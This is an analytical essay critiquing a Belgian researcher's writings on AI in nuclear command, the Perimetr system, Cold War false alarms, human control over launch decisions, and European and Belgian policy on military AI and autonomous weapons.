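In his 2025 article, De Neve uses a Cold War example to show that automated retaliation is an old idea. The Soviet Union put Perimetr into service in 1985 to allow a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Sensors monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors and radiation, and the system checked whether military communications had gone silent. A command rocket would then radio the launch order to the surviving missiles.

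De Neve describes Perimetr's automation in two ways. In one passage, the system can launch the missiles entirely by itself if it detects no human signal to stop, and in the next, it depends on an initial human decision to switch it on. Both could be true if people had no further role once the system was on, but historians say they did. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman describes duty officers in a deep bunker who would take the final step. Geist and Lohn, who rely on Hoffman, write that the Soviet Union apparently rejected a fully automatic version and that Perimetr always required a human in the loop. In 2021 De Neve cited them for nearly the opposite claim, that Perimetr would retaliate automatically even if nobody was left to decide.

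He also says that Perimetr was meant to show the United States that retaliation was certain. But a threat cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it, and Moscow kept Perimetr secret. The Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. In a 2009 *Wired* article that De Neve cites, Nicholas Thompson gives a more convincing purpose, which was to let leaders wait and see whether an alarm was false, because they knew that retaliation was assured.

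The American Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS), which De Neve calls the "equivalent" of Perimetr, matched only Perimetr's command rocket. ERCS was a radio transmitter on a Minuteman II missile, which crews would launch on orders from higher command to pass instructions to the nuclear forces. It had no sensors to detect an attack and made no decisions. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE), a research project of the late 1980s, did use AI. It aimed to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 crews to attack Soviet mobile launchers. SAPE is more an example of hunting an enemy's missiles than of automatic retaliation.

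De Neve infers from SAPE that the United States seems to have gone further than other powers in bringing AI into nuclear procedures, but SAPE was a planning experiment, which is weak evidence for that. The crew in Perimetr's bunker strengthens his broader claim that governments have always left the decision to launch to people.

### What the false alarms prove

De Neve's main evidence for human judgement is three false alarms. In November 1979, someone loaded an exercise into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and the screens showed a massive Soviet strike. Officers checked the radars and found no sign of an attack.

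By De Neve's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call one night in June 1980 warning that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to wake the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, told the same story in his memoirs but blamed an exercise tape, which would place it in 1979. De Neve's date fits better, because the 1979 alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, and the 3 June 1980 alarm at about 2.26 a.m. In the 1980 case, a failing chip had also put 2s in place of 0s in the count of missiles, which would explain figures like 220 and 2,200. The chip was in a device that passed on messages, so no program had misjudged a threat, although De Neve's 2021 study lists the case as an error of assessment.

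In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

De Neve concludes that human judgement is indispensable. The three cases show that it can work, but they are a poor measure of how reliable it is. Even if people missed such errors 63 per cent of the time, they would still catch three in a row about once in twenty tries. They surely miss far fewer than that, since officers also dismissed many minor alarms. But if they had failed in a major one, there might be nobody left to record it, so the record may be biased towards successes. There was also no attack in any of the three cases, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would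 have been right each time. The cases therefore cannot show whether people would recognise a real attack.

People have also misread correct information from machines. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

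An independent check against radar was part of what helped in 1979 and 1983. An AI that combined the data from all the sensors into one assessment might take this check away from the officer, even if the officer remained in charge.

### Is AI a strategic rupture?

De Neve draws four lessons from this history, borrowing them from Benjamin Hautecouverture, a French specialist in nuclear deterrence. First, automation and machine learning have not so far changed the basis of strategy. Second, states have studied automation largely to understand what their adversaries were building, and they often misunderstood each other. For example, Soviet officers saw Perimetr as stabilising, while Western observers saw it as dangerous. Third, the technology repeatedly proved inadequate, so armed forces returned to human control and multiple checks. Fourth, concerns about safety and responsibility generally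 made armed forces cautious.

These lessons describe the past well but offer limited reassurance. If armed forces kept people in control because the machines were unreliable, more reliable machines remove part of the reason for doing so. De Neve himself recognizes that Perimetr followed fixed rules, whereas modern AI adapts and can reach conclusions its operators do not understand.

He nevertheless concludes that AI "is not in itself a strategic rupture" and that its effect will depend on the law, doctrine and culture of the states that use it. That is true, but it is also true of almost any weapon. He also overstates how much control each state has over the outcome. If China believes that American AI can find its missiles, it may put them on higher alert regardless of American doctrine. Geist and Lohn stress that a tracking system need only seem effective to be destabilising.

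The 2021 study also discusses the nature of war, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz saw as a violent contest of wills for political ends. Allen and Husain think hyperwar would end this contest between human minds. De Neve replies that AI changes how states fight but not what war is, and that new methods have always joined old ones instead of replacing them. He says this holds only if AI does not produce its own AI systems, algorithms or weapons. That condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2021, because AI now writes much of the software its successors are built from, though people still direct the work.

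De Roucy-Rochegonde reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at people instead of machines. She argues that war is an act of human will, so AI changes it by changing the people who wage it. She thinks that soldiers lose judgement as they come to approve whatever a system proposes, that responsibility for mistakes disappears, and that killing without personal risk undermines the morality of their profession.

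Much of this is plausible, but artillery and bombers had already put distance between soldiers and their victims. If that kind of distance changes the nature of war, the change began long before AI. Her examples also involve governments using violence for political ends, which is what Clausewitz meant by war. De Neve's argument about the definition of war is stronger, but hers matters more for the risk of war, because a leader who merely endorses a machine's advice may fail to stop a crisis that a more independent leader would have stopped. De Neve comes close to making this point when he says politicians will very likely hide behind the supposed objectivity of machines.

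### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees this as a sign of growing international consensus. France, Britain and the United States had already addressed the subject in a joint 2022 working paper. But the Biden–Xi agreement covers only the launch, not the use of AI in early warning or advice.

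No international framework dealt solely with AI and nuclear weapons as of March 2025, according to SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025). States had discussed the subject only in wider talks on military AI or nuclear arms. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia did not support it, and such resolutions do not bind states.

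A binding limit would be hard to enforce. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that compliance would be difficult to verify even with highly intrusive inspections, and that AI could strengthen human control in some roles. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* predicts that AI in nuclear operations will weaken human control and make miscalculation more likely. Both can be right because a system that guards warheads against intruders carries different risks from one used to warn a president that an attack has begun.

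The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, offers another forum. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, describes discussions of AI there as vague and expects resistance to any talk of nuclear command. She suggests starting with a less sensitive topic, such as using AI to help international nuclear inspectors.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed final document. De Neve's August paper, *The NPT After the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), exam, examines why. In the abstract, he points to the modernisation of arsenals, the decline of arms control, Russia's nuclear threats, weaker security guarantees, the Iranian crisis and the loss of American leadership. The abstract does not mention AI, and none of his ten papers on IRSD's *Focus Papers* list has AI in its title.

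## What should Belgium and Europe do, and how far have they gone?

In 2021 De Neve advised Belgium and its allies both to invest in AI and to regulate it, because he thinks neither works without the other. In the study's summary, he calls for spending on new technologies, better scientific and technical education, and access to the knowledge that private technology companies hold. He also wants new rules and confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reassure one another about their forces. Belgium should pursue these aims through NATO and the EU. A government that does not understand the technology cannot negotiate sensible limits on it, so every country in the talks needs some expertise of its own. This is sound, but the diplomatic part of his advice is vague because he names no specific confidence-building measure.

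De Neve called for joint action because he thought Europe had started late and scattered its efforts. Britain had put 1 billion pounds into AI, France 1.5 billion euros over five years and Germany 3 billion euros up to 2025, but mostly in national programmes. He saw more competition than cooperation between Britain and France. American and Chinese companies controlled most of the data that Europeans produced online. Several NATO agencies had AI projects, but no NATO summit had put AI on its agenda.

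His longest example of European failure is the Human Brain Project, an EU programme to simulate the brain on a supercomputer, with a planned budget of 1.2 billion euros over ten years. Hundreds of scientists protested against its management and direction. De Neve thinks the European Commission wanted products before anyone understood the brain. That may be a fair criticism of a neuroscience programme, but it is little guide to developing AI, since companies that wanted products built today's language models without first understanding the brain.

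Soon after he wrote, in October 2021, NATO adopted an AI strategy with six principles of responsible use. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven system for its headquarters. The purchase gave NATO commanders a private company's product, not the knowledge De Neve wanted governments to have. De Neve's *Edge of Tomorrow*, published in January 2024, again urged European and NATO cooperation, this time on AI, biotechnology and quantum technology together, and called for rules to limit their spread and misuse.

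### Why Belgium would have a say

The 2025 article ends with five recommendations for Belgium and the EU. De Neve argues that Belgium's place in NATO entitles it to be heard, even though it has no nuclear weapons of its own. Belgium is a founding member of both NATO and the EU. It takes part in extended deterrence, the arrangement by which American nuclear weapons protect allies, and hosts infrastructure for it. Independent experts believe the United States keeps nuclear bombs at the Kleine Brogel air base. Belgium also works on projects of the European Defence Fund (EDF), which pays for joint military research, and takes part in European and UN talks on AI.

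These are good reasons for Belgium to speak up in NATO, where it has a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group. They are weaker reasons to do so in the EU, which has no nuclear forces. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, does not take part in the Nuclear Planning Group. Neither NATO nor the EU gives Belgium any influence over Russian or Chinese command systems.

### A person who approves or a person who can object

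De Neve first recommends that Belgium and its European partners reaffirm human control over nuclear decisions. They would write the principle into EU doctrine on technologies with civil and military uses, and into the NATO operational frameworks to which Belgium contributes. AI could help with analysis and modelling but could never act on its own in a decision to use nuclear weapons. NATO's three nuclear powers already accepted human control in 2022, so a further statement would add little unless it defined the principle more precisely.

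De Neve makes the requirement for human control less precise by accepting a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" as though the two were interchangeable. A system with a person in the loop does not act until that person approves, while a system with a person on the loop acts unless someone stops it.

The difference matters most when the person cannot respond. Suppose a false alarm reaches an officer who has five minutes to check it, and the communications fail. A system with a person in the loop does not launch because nobody has approved it, while one with a person on the loop launches because nobody has objected. In a real attack, the first system might fail to retaliate. But a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate later, and nobody can recall a missile launched by mistake. Requiring approval is therefore much safer for nuclear weapons. A right to object makes more sense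 for a defence like Iron Dome, where a mistaken launch usually just wastes an interceptor.

De Neve describes Perimetr in two ways, and in one of them it launches unless a person stops it. That would be a system with a person on the loop, so the wording of his recommendation would allow it. He surely does not intend this, since he says in the preceding sentence that AI must never act autonomously in such decisions. In 2021 he suggested a better rule for autonomous weapons, that a precise human decision should come immediately before the strike. Applied to nuclear weapons, that rule would prohibit a system that launches unless a person stops it.

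### Standards that a supplier could fail

He next proposes a European framework for the explainability and robustness of military AI, above all in command, targeting and strategic warning. Commanders should not have to rely on systems whose reasoning nobody can assess. Belgium would develop the framework with its partners, drawing on the IRSD, its Cyber Command and its universities, which De Neve says already help evaluate EDF-funded AI projects.

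The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves room for such a framework because it does not cover AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. De Neve does not mention this exemption, though it is the best argument for his proposal. The French Comité d'éthique de la défense, which advises the armed forces minister, approves of the exemption in *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. It notes that defence is a matter for the member states and that international law takes precedence. It also fears that the Act's 113 articles of civil rules could hold back European research so much that French forces would have to use "other people's AI".

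If the standards in De Neve's framework applied only to systems developed in Europe, armies could avoid them by buying abroad. Applying the standards to all purchases would treat suppliers equally, but some of the best products might not meet them. Governments would then have to accept a weaker system or grant an exception.

De Neve does not say what a system would have to do to pass, but the French committee is more specific. It says transparency requires giving designers, commanders and users enough information to understand how and why a system reached a result. Robustness includes how the system performs under enemy attack or on data unlike its training data, and whether it can recover after a failure. An evaluator could turn much of this into tests. NATO's 2021 principles already include explainability, so a European framework would be useful mainly if it supplied such tests.

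The EU already attaches conditions to military AI through its budget. The 2021 regulation that set up the EDF denies money to lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against people, with an exception for early warning and countermeasures. The rule is binding, unlike NATO's principles, but it does not stop a member state from developing such a weapon with its own money.

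### Projects that had already ended

De Neve also wants Belgium to protect AI systems better against poisoned data, manipulated information and systematic bias. He suggests working through the SPARTA project and the centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation). Belgium could also propose that the next EDF programme include research on the security of algorithms used in strategic settings.

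SPARTA, a European cybersecurity research network, ended in 2022, three years before De Neve recommended using it. The Helsinki centre was still operating when he wrote, though the United States announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw. The EDF is the more promising route because it can pay for research over several years. Protection would also cost money at home. The French committee recommends that armed forces train and test their models on data they control, and says they must accept the cost. That cost may be high for a small army, because it has less data of its own and depends more on what its allies share.

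The fourth proposal is a permanent European body on AI and deterrence. Its civilian and military experts, ethicists and technologists would study the long-term effects of military automation and advise the European institutions. De Neve wants it to learn from SIPRI, UNIDIR (the UN's disarmament research institute), RAND and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). GPAI had merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024, so it was no longer a separate organisation when he wrote.

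A new body would need to offer something these institutes do not, most obviously access to officials and classified information. De Neve does not say who would grant that access or pay for the body. EU members also disagree about nuclear deterrence. Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, while France bases its security on them. A body that answered to all member states might therefore struggle to agree on more than general warnings. An advisory group of the countries that take part in NATO's nuclear planning would have a narrower range of views but a better chance of seeing how the systems work.

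Finally, De Neve wants Belgium to press at the UN and in the disarmament talks in Geneva for a European initiative on AI in nuclear deterrence, which would lead to an international code of conduct for AI in sensitive strategic systems. Belgium has a tradition of disarmament diplomacy, and a code could prevent legal grey areas. States can also agree on a code more easily than on a treaty, because a code does not bind them.

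A code of this kind already exists for military AI in general, and its history shows how hard it is to include nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on responsible military use of AI that included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. The version opened for states to endorse that November, which Belgium supports, left that commitment out. De Neve's initiative would have to restore the commitment the United States dropped, and Russia and China would then have to accept it.

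### Why he separates autonomous weapons from AI

De Neve takes the international talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, as a model for this code. States began these talks in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2021, De Neve dismissed the attempt to write rules for weapons that did not yet exist as little more than empty gestures. He does not explain why his view changed. A voluntary code would avoid some of his objections to a ban, but negotiators would still have to define the systems it covers.

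In the 2021 study he accuses campaigners of lumping together AI, LAWS and remotely piloted armed drones, sometimes deliberately. He thinks armed drones raise no new legal problem, since the legality of a strike depends on whether there is an armed conflict and how the attacker uses the drone, just as with a cruise missile. In his view, truly autonomous weapons did not exist, because a person always made the decision to fire.

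The last claim depends on his strict definition of autonomy, which requires that a machine be able to step outside its rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without human intervention. Some weapons did that long before 2021. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, flies over an area, looks for radar signals and dives on their source. De Neve also thinks the campaigners should explain why cruise missiles never caused the same alarm. Under the ICRC's definition, the difference is that a person normally chooses a cruise missile's target before launch.

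De Neve gives several reasons against a moratorium. Regulators need precise technical information, which states will not share. Nobody can say exactly when a system becomes autonomous, so a state could always argue that its weapon falls outside the definition. A moratorium would encourage secrecy, and negotiating one might lead manufacturers to rush their products into use before any rules took effect. He considers existing law adaptable enough. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its member states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

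As a precedent, De Neve cites the London Naval Conference of 1930, which he says hardened national positions instead of reducing fleets. The example is poorly chosen, because the conference produced a treaty in which Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, though France and Italy stayed out of that part. States also agreed in 1995, under the convention that now covers the LAWS talks, to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely.

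But De Neve's point about definitions still holds despite this example. Inspectors can examine what a laser is built to do, whereas a drone's autonomy can depend on software that an army could change overnight so that the drone no longer waits for approval. This makes a ban hard to verify, and it is equally a problem for the Article 36 reviews he prefers.

### What the law allows and what is right

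De Neve reports that supporters of LAWS expect these machines to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. They argue that a robot could get close to a target before anyone fired, and would feel neither fear nor anger. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a test under which a robot would have to respect humanitarian law at least as well as a person in the same conditions.

De Neve reports these arguments but doubts that such machines will arrive soon. The law requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, but in many wars civilians carry guns and fighters drive ordinary cars. More sensors do not reveal what a person with a gun intends to do. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A robot could pass Arkin's test in a hundred rehearsed situations and fail in the next one, because an enemy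 would look for situations that nobody had rehearsed.

De Neve insists most on separating law, which determines what is permitted, from ethics, which concerns what is good. He says humanitarian law does not strictly forbid letting a machine kill, though many people think this violates human dignity. He criticises the ICRC for mixing legal and ethical arguments, then concedes that the confusion is only apparent, since ethics can and should guide how people write and interpret the law.

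The concession is necessary because humanitarian law itself refers to moral standards. Under the Martens clause, which the same additional protocol repeats, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people even where no treaty covers their case. Lawyers disagree about how much this clause can prohibit on its own. Still, it gives the appeal to dignity some basis in law, so the appeal is more than the ethical argument presented as a legal one that De Neve at first suggests it is.

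### Where the Belgian and French positions differ from his

The Belgian government is more open to a ban than De Neve. In 2018 the Belgian parliament passed a resolution in favour of banning lethal autonomous weapons. Naessens (2025), a member of Belgium's negotiating team in Geneva, writes in *Les armes autonomes et les défis de leur régulation* that Belgium insists on meaningful human control and has not ruled out joining a process that could lead to a widely supported ban or regulation. The Netherlands wants a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia prefer more flexibility. At a recent round of talks, Belgium also warned that terrorists could obtain such weapons.

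Belgium and De Neve largely agree on responsibility. Belgium holds commanders responsible for the autonomous weapons they use, just as it does for their subordinates. De Neve wrote in 2021 that technology could never relieve the people in the chain of command of their responsibility. But Naessens admits that the principle becomes hard to apply when a system decides without meaningful supervision. A commander is liable for crimes he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. If the weapon's behaviour surprised even its designers, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the commander should have known.

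Belgium also has a legal commission to carry out the reviews that De Neve favours. It examines every new weapon, means or method of warfare that the armed forces are studying or want to acquire, and advises the chief of defence. Naessens warns that a system that keeps learning after its review may behave in ways the reviewers never saw. France addresses this by repeating the review when a change to a weapon could affect its legality, and the French committee wants reviews to continue throughout the life of any system that includes AI.

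The *Avis* supports De Neve's main distinction, between autonomous weapons and the much broader category of military AI. Since AI is not itself a weapon, a treaty could not ban it as one, but some uses may be unlawful, for example if nobody can limit their effects. The committee also shares his concern about lost skills and recommends that soldiers learn to notice when a system is failing and to fight without it.

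The committee disagrees with De Neve about when a person must decide. His 2021 rule requires a human decision immediately before a strike. The committee lets commanders raise or lower the level of automation according to the situation, because people may be too slow to handle every threat in a mass attack. That is reasonable for shooting down missiles but riskier for attacks on people, since the pressure to automate would be greatest in intense fighting, when mistakes are also most likely. The committee says that human responsibility has no exceptions, but a commander who set the level of automation an hour earlier has much less control over a particular strike than one who approved it.

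### Belgium's priorities for 2030

AI does not appear among the main priorities of the Belgian armed forces. In June 2026 the chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, gave an interview to the Belgisch Militair Tijdschrift (2026), the journal that had published De Neve's article a year earlier. He described an internal plan, FOCUS 2030, with four priorities: readiness, more staff, faster delivery of new equipment and the agreed growth in spending. He also drew lessons from the war in Ukraine about air defence, the arms industry and drones. He did not mention AI, but nobody asked him about it, and one interview is not a full account of policy.

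Some of Vansina's remarks do bear on De Neve's advice. He said the armed forces have four candidates for every post but struggle to attract enough computer specialists, doctors, pilots and mechanics. This shortage supports the 2021 call for more technical training. Vansina also blamed national economic interests for slow progress towards a common European arms industry, much as De Neve had blamed national rivalry for Europe's weakness in AI. The Cyber Command tries to answer disinformation with facts, which helps the public but does not protect an AI system whose training data an enemy has altered.

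Vansina and Naessens agree with De Neve on some points, but neither refers to his recommendations, and the agreement does not show that he influenced them. Belgium's most concrete safeguard is the legal review of weapons, but the country depends on foreign suppliers for autonomous systems. Naessens suggests that it join European projects and build its own expertise in certifying algorithms. Without that expertise, and without access to a supplier's test results and training data, the reviewers would have to accept much of what the supplier told them without checking it.
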